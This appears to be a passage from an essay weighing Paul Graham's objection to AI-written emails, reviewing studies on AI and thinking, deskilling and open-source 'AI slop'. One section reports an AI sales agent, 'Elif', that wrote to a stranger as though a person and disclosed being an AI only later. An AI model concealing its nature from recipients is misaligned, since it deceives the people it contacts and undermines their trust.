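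She could also discover the gap if her cofounder asked where the figure comes from, if she tried to put it in a spreadsheet, or if she asked Claude what a sceptical investor would want to know. Each of these would force her to make the claim exact, so the thinking doesn't have to happen while she drafts. Drafting has the advantage that she can notice the gap on her own.

Revising an AI draft could work too, if she questioned every sentence. But most people don't seem to do that. The writers in the British experiment on political paragraphs and the freelancers applying for jobs mostly accepted the AI's text with little or no editing.

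Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, is more permissive than Grunewald. Mollick spent decades developing his own style, with help from good teachers, rewrites and mean comments online, and thinks he would have lost something important if AI had let him skip that. But he also writes that "writing may not be thinking for everyone", and that AI can help people who struggle to communicate. He thinks that, in principle, a polished email no more needs to come from a human mind than a column of arithmetic does.

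Mollick worries about people who use AI by default. His colleagues at Wharton call this "cognitive surrender", which means that people stop thinking about a problem and accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong. Mollick has AI check all his writing and act as different readers, which Grunewald would also accept. They disagree mainly about people who have AI compose the sentences, and much of that disagreement depends on whether those people have already done the thinking elsewhere.

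### Whether an investor email needs it

A founder doesn't have to work anything out to ask Graham to move a call to Thursday. But in a first pitch she has to explain, in perhaps 120 words, what the company does and why anyone would pay for it. While writing it, she may find that she has in mind two kinds of customer who want different things.

By the time she writes to her tenth investor, she has probably settled such questions. If she then has Claude adapt the email for Graham, she skips little thinking about her company, though perhaps some about why she is writing to him in particular. She may also have done most of her thinking while talking to customers, and then even her first email would only report her conclusions. So Graham's theory about writing gives him less reason to object to a routine email than to a business plan that an LLM wrote from scratch.

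A practical test is whether the founder can explain her email if Graham calls and asks how she calculated those lifetime costs. Mollick describes a small Anthropic study in which programmers used AI for an unfamiliar task. Those who simply let it do the work couldn't answer questions about what they had done, and a founder who used AI that way would struggle to answer Graham. The programmers who asked it to explain itself, or used it for only part of the work, seemed to avoid the problem.

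### Essays written with and without AI

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on AI and essay writing, reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They divided 54 people from neighbouring universities into three equal groups. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine without AI answers, and the third used no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

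After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Once participants knew the question was coming, most ChatGPT users could quote a sentence correctly. Four failed in the second session and six in the third, compared with two in each of the other groups in both sessions.

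It is also unsurprising that people remember sentences better if they composed them. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that being able to quote a sentence is a poor measure of learning and that understanding matters more. In their interviews, Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but they did not report the answers.

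In the EEG recordings, activity in different parts of the brain appeared least closely connected in the ChatGPT group. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign that those participants were less engaged. Stanković and colleagues reply that the weaker connections could also reflect a different strategy, shifts of attention or lower motivation. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as this one had.

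The fourth session matters most for Graham's prediction because it tested whether the effect lasted. Of the eighteen people who came back, the nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and the other nine switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues found that the former ChatGPT users' brains were still less engaged than those of practised unaided writers, and called this "cognitive debt".

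The study contradicts itself about which participants could quote their essays in that session, as Stanković and colleagues point out. The results section reports that seven of the nine former ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine people newly using it. The discussion section reports the opposite. If the results section is right, most of the former users could remember their words as soon as they wrote them themselves, so their poor recall was not lasting. Either way, nine people per group is too few to support a prediction about the next two decades.

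The experiment also can't show whether the thinking happens in coming up with ideas or in writing them down. The website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* lists as a limitation that the researchers did not separate the two. A founder who dictates her points relies on that distinction.

A larger experiment varied when people could use AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 Americans to imagine they were city councillors deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company that had polluted the water, in exchange for clean-up money. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents. Essay scores depended mostly on the number of valid arguments, and participants later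 summarised as many documents as they could from memory.

| When participants had AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had AI from the start, while those given 30 minutes appeared to do better if they began alone. This reversal is statistically clear overall, but the difference between any two of the 30-minute essay scores could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that recall fell, from 2.99 to 2.03 documents. That result supports the MIT finding about memory with a measure closer to understanding.

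People who had AI from the start also gained little from the extra 20 minutes. They came up with hardly any more arguments of their own, while people who started alone came up with about two more. People who had AI only in the final third made as many arguments as those who never had it, but theirs were less one-sided. Several had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot gave them points in favour of it.

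This supports Blake Scholl's advice, in reply to Graham's posts, to write first and ask AI for feedback afterwards. It is weaker evidence about AI-written email, because few participants copied the chatbot's text. Those who did worse were mostly writing their own sentences, so a founder who writes her own email can also let an LLM do too much of her thinking if she consults it too early.

Less original ideas could be another sign that people are thinking less. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance (2026)*, 247 people each produced two usable essays. AI improved the essays, but people who used a single model had more similar ideas than people who worked alone. Those who had access to both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote equally good essays without this loss of variety. The similarity may therefore come largely from many people consulting the same model. A founder could think hard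 about her pitch and still end up with much the same idea as other founders who asked Claude.

### Later work without AI

Graham's prediction is about ability, so the most relevant experiments test people after taking the AI away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 participants. In the second, people practised fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had practised with AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others.

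The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Both groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so people less interested in fractions may have been more likely to ask for answers.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by influencing how people used the AI. Its 704 participants also practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some of those with this assistant, chosen at random, saw messages about how much they were relying on it and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for an answer and raised the odds of solving a final-test problem by about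 half. They also encouraged people to reflect on what they understood, which may explain some of the improvement. Offering points for using less help made no detectable difference.

Two school experiments that Mollick describes suggest that the same is true over longer periods. In the first, about a thousand high school students in Turkey studied mathematics. Those with plain ChatGPT did better homework and thought they were learning more, but did worse than their classmates in an exam without it. In the second, close to a thousand students at ten schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. Some had an AI tutor that chose a personalised sequence of problems for them. They scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others in a final exam without AI, which by some estimates is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling.

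Mollick attributes the different results to how the students used AI. Comparing the two experiments can't prove this, because they also differed in subject and country. The Turkish experiment included a better comparison, since some students had a version of the AI designed to guide them instead of giving them solutions. Maier and colleagues report that this version prevented the loss, while Liu and colleagues say it partly reduced it. Either way, students on the same course learned more from the AI that guided them than from the one that gave them solutions.

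Neither school experiment tested writing. People who read a good letter can see most of what makes it good, whereas seeing only the answer to a fraction problem, such as "7/12", doesn't teach them how to solve it. Lira and colleagues tested whether people can learn from AI writing in this way. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as "Less is more". Some participants then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without help.

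People who had practised with AI wrote the best letters, 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone, and their lead was just as large the next day. They had also spent less time and effort practising. In a later experiment, people who only read a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as people who practised with the tool. Most outsiders who saw the design predicted that practising alone would teach people more.

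This counts against Graham's prediction that people who use AI will become unable to write, at least for a skill that people can pick up from an example. It counts much less against his claim about thinking, because Lira and colleagues gave participants a finished letter to improve, so nobody had to work out what to say. An LLM also scored the results on the same five principles that the tool applied. The advantage was smaller when people compared pairs of letters. They preferred letters by those who had practised with AI 54% of the time, against 50% for those who had practised alone.

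The experiments that required people to come up with ideas are less encouraging. Maier and colleagues cite one in which LLM help with creative tasks made people less creative when they later worked alone. So a founder may become a better writer by learning from Claude how to shorten a paragraph, but if she always asks it what to say, she may find it harder to work that out herself.

Using AI may also affect people's confidence in their writing. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study of Korean undergraduates, found that students who had AI help only with ideas became more confident in their writing, while those who had help only with sentences became less confident. Graham suspects that some founders feel they can't write well unaided. If the pilot's result holds up, having an LLM write their sentences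 could be one reason.

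## Whether his view fits his support for AI

Graham could be right about AI-written emails and still be inconsistent. He invests in AI and urges founders to build with it, but refuses to read the emails it writes for them. The commenter who accused him of "cognitive dissonance", or holding conflicting beliefs, did not develop the point, but there is a serious argument for it.

### The charge

Graham has supported AI publicly for years. In August 2023 he wrote that it was "the solution to far more problems than its developers even knew existed". Mollman (2023) reports in Fortune that Graham had noticed many experts among Y Combinator's latest founders using AI on problems that people in their fields had long failed to solve. When someone replied that procurement badly needed this, Graham answered that he had met that day with two startups working on it.

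In April 2026, a month before he complained about the emails, Graham called AI the "biggest opportunity for would-be startup founders". He added that the most undervalued opportunity was probably startup ideas that didn't involve AI, because everyone else would overlook them. The same month he wrote that AI was giving many hard-working founders "the growth they deserve".

If one of those founders grew her company by sending LLM-written sales emails under her own name, Graham would be celebrating growth that came from emails he would refuse to finish reading and that he considers an attempt to trick the recipient.

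Futurism argued more broadly that writing, in language or code, is what LLMs do. If people shouldn't use them to write whole emails, essays or pitch decks, it said, only "niche" uses remain, and investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect wider use than that.

This doesn't follow, because a ban on all three would still let founders use AI to write code. In March 2026, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said that in some batches roughly half the startups were producing 10,000 to 20,000 lines of code a day, according to Observer's *Y Combinator CEO Garry Tan Says A.I. Is Changing Who Gets Into YC* (2026). Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but coding on that scale isn't a niche use. Briefly's *Why Paul Graham advises against founding a startup in high school* quotes Graham saying that AI is good at scutwork, meaning tedious routine tasks. That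 may be part of what he means by using it "in the right way", though a busy founder could reply that emailing 50 investors is scutwork too.

### Judging the product and judging the sender

The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that people judge a product by whether it works, but they also judge a personal message as evidence about its sender. A customer whose accounting software adds up correctly has no reason to care who wrote the code, while an investor reading a founder's first email is trying to learn about the founder.

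Graham's 2024 essay treated writing as a special case before the commenter challenged him. In a post about schools, he recommended having some classes where students use AI and others where they learn to write without it. He rejected the comparison with calculators, arguing that writing involves much more thinking than arithmetic.

In *Confessions of an Unrepentant Slop Snob*, Majors (2026) draws a similar distinction after first resisting it. Majors, chief technology officer of the software company Honeycomb, spent months telling colleagues that only outcomes matter, not how people produce them. Meanwhile, she was deleting newsletters that sounded like AI and looking down on the people who wrote them. She eventually concluded that language can be functional, as in a formal proof, or relational, as in a note to a colleague, and that AI causes offence mainly in relational language.

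The reply has a weakness, however, because people also use code to judge its author. Tan says he cares less and less about a founder's university or past employers and is more interested in their repository on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. If Claude wrote the repository, Tan has much the same problem as Graham does with the emails. So the distinction depends on what the reader uses the text for. A customer can use code as a product while an investor uses the same code to judge the founder, and to be consistent, Graham would have to discount AI-written code when it is used to judge the founder.

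### Cases in between

A pitch deck, the slides a founder shows investors, contains both facts and reasoning. If an LLM turns accurate sales figures into a chart, the investor loses nothing. If it also writes the slide explaining why the company will beat its competitors, the investor may credit the founder with reasoning she hasn't done. A deck is still less worrying than an email, because she usually has to present it and answer questions.

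Documentation, such as instructions for using a program, is almost purely functional. Few people read it to find out about its author, so by Graham's reasoning it is acceptable for AI to write it. Alpert (2026) gives a different reason for care, which is that many people read what one person writes. If AI saves the writer half an hour but adds two minutes of padding for each of 40 readers, the team loses a net 50 minutes.

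Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, are a particularly good test of the distinction. Each has a description that explains the change to its reviewer, and AI can now write both the change and the description. AI agents prepare most of the changes to Willison's own projects, according to *Hide your slop PR descriptions* (Willison, 2026). Their descriptions are accurate and thorough, but Willison's instant reaction is "I'm not reading all of that", even when the work described is Willison's own. Willison therefore writes or selects a short introduction to go at the top, and folds the rest away under the name of the model that wrote it.

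Other people who are happy to let AI write code also object to using it to write to other people. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Kenton Varda, who had barred an entire team from using AI to write descriptions of code changes. The AI's descriptions listed details that anyone could see in the code and left out what the change was for. Laravel's *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions* accepts that agents do much of the programming, but argues that people should write the explanation, partly because writing it forces them to understand the change.

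These programmers show that Graham's combination of views is common among heavy users of AI, not just an investor's prejudice. But they also suggest that his stated reasons don't fully explain the dislike. Nobody was deceiving Willison about his own pull requests, and he wasn't using them to judge a stranger's ability. The remaining reason for dislike was the prospect of spending longer reading a text than anyone had spent writing it.

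Sales emails from AI products are a harder case for Graham. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a pitch from "Elif" for a tool that scores pull requests. Danjou asked how many customers the tool had and learned that it had none, and that Elif was an AI agent working for a researcher in Arizona. Danjou found the exchange more useful than most sales emails from people and kept talking, but admitted that Elif might have sent 500 other emails that day.

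Graham objects to emails "signed by a human", so his complaint wouldn't cover an agent that identified itself as an AI. Elif did so only in a later message, after Danjou had replied to what looked like an ordinary person. If Graham invested in a company selling an agent like Elif, he could consistently ask that the agent identify itself in the first line. It would be harder to defend investing in software that writes to strangers under its customers' names. He could invest in a product he merely disliked, but he would have a reason not to if he thought it deceived people.

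Volunteer software projects disagree about whether to accept AI-written code from strangers, though they should accept it easily if all that matters is whether the code works. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit's r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects* reports that the Linux kernel has accepted AI-assisted code since April 2026 under formal rules, which require contributors to disclose the AI and take responsibility for the result. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers (the people who review and approve changes). About a third of projects formally allowed such code and one in ten banned it, and respondents thought about a quarter of submissions were low quality or AI-generated. A maintainer has to read a change before knowing whether it works, so even functional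 text can waste the reader's time.

### The receiving end

Futurism quoted another reply to Graham, which called it ironic that supporters of AI dislike being "on the receiving end of AI work". This is false as a general claim, since anyone who asks Claude a question receives AI work, and three quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI tools to help check what others submit.

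The remark is much more accurate about AI work that somebody else requested. At Honeycomb, people who asked a colleague a question were angry to get replies beginning "Claude says…". They had wanted to know what the colleague thought, and could have asked Claude themselves. Meilisearch offers AI-powered search, which its customers choose to use. But it refuses AI-generated code, documentation and comments from outside contributors, according to the website Open Source Says No. Its maintainers don't choose what strangers send them.

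A person can like using AI and dislike receiving emails written with it without contradiction. A user decides what to ask and can stop at any time, while a recipient is inconvenienced to make things easier for the sender. Graham would be a hypocrite if he sent founders AI-written emails under his own name, but his critics pointed only to his enthusiasm for AI. The more serious worry is that founders benefit from AI-written email while making things worse for its readers.

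### When every sender gains and everyone loses

Senders can eventually lose as well. Suppose many founders write to one investor. Writing her own email takes a founder 4 points of effort, and having AI write it takes 1. If most of the emails are human-written, the investor reads carefully, and his attention is worth 12 points to each founder. If most are AI-written and he can't tell which, he skims them all, and his attention is worth only 5. The table shows what one founder gains after subtracting her effort, and what the investor gains from the emails.

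| | Other founders write their own | Other founders use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who writes her own | 8 | 1 |
| Founder who uses AI | 11 | 4 |
| Investor | 10 | 3 |

She gains 3 points by using AI, whatever the others do. So does every other founder, so they all use it. Each founder ends up with 4 points instead of 8, and the investor gets 3 instead of 10.

Something similar seems to be happening in open source software, whose code anyone may inspect and improve. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, a maintainer's complaint, Neil (2026) points out that recruiters look at GitHub profiles. A programmer can improve their profile by asking Claude to find projects, look for faults and submit fixes, without caring about any of the projects, while volunteers do the reviewing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey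 and Vanderose, 2026) cites earlier work that calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals overuse a shared resource, here the reviewers' attention, until they deplete it.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop. They found 62 from January 2026 and 342 from May. Some of the increase may come from maintainers adopting the label. Only 76 projects had used it, and two of them accounted for over 40% of the cases. Contributors disclosed using AI in 14% of cases.

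This also hurts honest contributors. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that GitHub now lets maintainers limit pull requests to people they have already added to a project, which also shuts out newcomers with good fixes. In October, the moderators of Reddit's open source forum banned projects built with AI and told people who don't speak English to go elsewhere, because the moderators couldn't tell AI-written English from a translation.

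The table's result depends on its assumptions. If the investor needs only a fact from the email, such as a new time for a call, he gives it the same attention whether the founder or AI wrote it. Every founder then gets 11 points by using AI, and nobody loses.

The result also changes if AI makes the messages more useful to the reader. In 2025, worthless AI-written reports of security flaws overwhelmed the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data. By April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the worthless reports had stopped and the project was getting more and more really good ones, nearly all done with AI's help. Better tools probably explain some of the improvement, but curl also stopped paying for reports in 2026, which removed a reason to send bad ones.

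Graham's own remedy, ignoring AI-written emails, works if he recognises enough of them. Let *a* be the value of his attention to a founder, *q* the share of AI-written emails he ignores, and *f* the share of human-written emails he ignores by mistake. Using AI saves her 3 points of effort, so it still pays if

*a* × (*q* − *f*) < 3

When most founders write their own emails, *a* is 12, and he can deter her if *q* exceeds *f* by more than 25 percentage points. Once most of them use AI, *a* is 5, and the gap has to exceed 60 points. Preventing the habit is therefore easier than reversing it. The participants in the LinkedIn experiment had a gap of 21 points, which is too small in either case. The frequent LLM users in Russell and colleagues' experiment had a gap of about 81 points, which is enough in both.

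### Whether the objection will fade

Steven Sinofsky expects resistance to AI to fade, as his professors' distrust of his printed essays did when the Macintosh arrived. In *232. From Typewriters to Transformers*, an essay in his newsletter Hardcore Software, he recalls that in 1983 teachers at his university worried that students who didn't draft by hand would never learn to write. They set up a comparison in which most students used pen and paper and a few used word processors. Apple launched the Macintosh in January 1984, students adopted it, and the comparison became pointless.

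Sinofsky takes this as evidence that the fear was only resistance to change. But by his account, the teachers never got their answer. People can drop an objection without learning that it was wrong, because the practice has become too common to resist, and this is what happened in the Macintosh story. A commenter on the essay also objects that word processors left the reasoning to the student, while AI may do the reasoning too.

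Danco suggests that readers may not dislike AI writing as much as they say. He sees signs of preference falsification, in which people publicly state preferences they don't hold, usually because of social pressure. He expects the market to reveal what readers really want, and thinks it presumptuous to assume that AI's prose will stay inferior for much longer. But he is unsure, and says he dislikes editing and publishing AI-written text himself. He typed every word of his essay, though he talked through some of the ideas with an LLM.

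Experiments in which readers don't know about the AI can't settle this. Readers of the British political paragraphs found the AI versions more informative, and the LinkedIn participants trusted reworked posts as much as originals. These results show that people can like AI-written text, but people object to its origin, which these readers didn't know. Someone may still sincerely want a real autograph even if they can't tell it from a forgery.

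Majors is a counterexample to Danco's suggestion, because her public position was more tolerant than her private behaviour. Her dislike grew as she saw more AI writing. In December 2025 she found some of Claude's phrases catchy, but by the following summer she was closing any blog post that sounded like AI. One person's experience can't establish a trend, and Niszczota and Grützner found that regular LLM users punished heavy AI use less than others did. Those users may have been more tolerant to begin with, so researchers would need to follow the same people as they use AI more to see whether their tolerance changes.

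A better test of sincerity would be to send subscribers the same AI-written newsletter, but label it as AI-written for only a random subset of them. If people who say they hate AI writing read and renew just as often when they see the label, Danco's suspicion would look right. If the label makes them more likely to cancel, even though no one else would see them do it, they probably mean what they say.

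Researchers could test whether the norm is fading by repeating an experiment on labelled messages every year with the same texts. A shrinking penalty would suggest that people are getting used to AI, since the quality of the writing would not have changed. If the penalty shrank for status reports but not for apologies and pitches, it would most likely be because readers still want some messages to come from a person. Counting complaints would be less informative, because an investor who has given up on emails from strangers no longer has a reason to complain.
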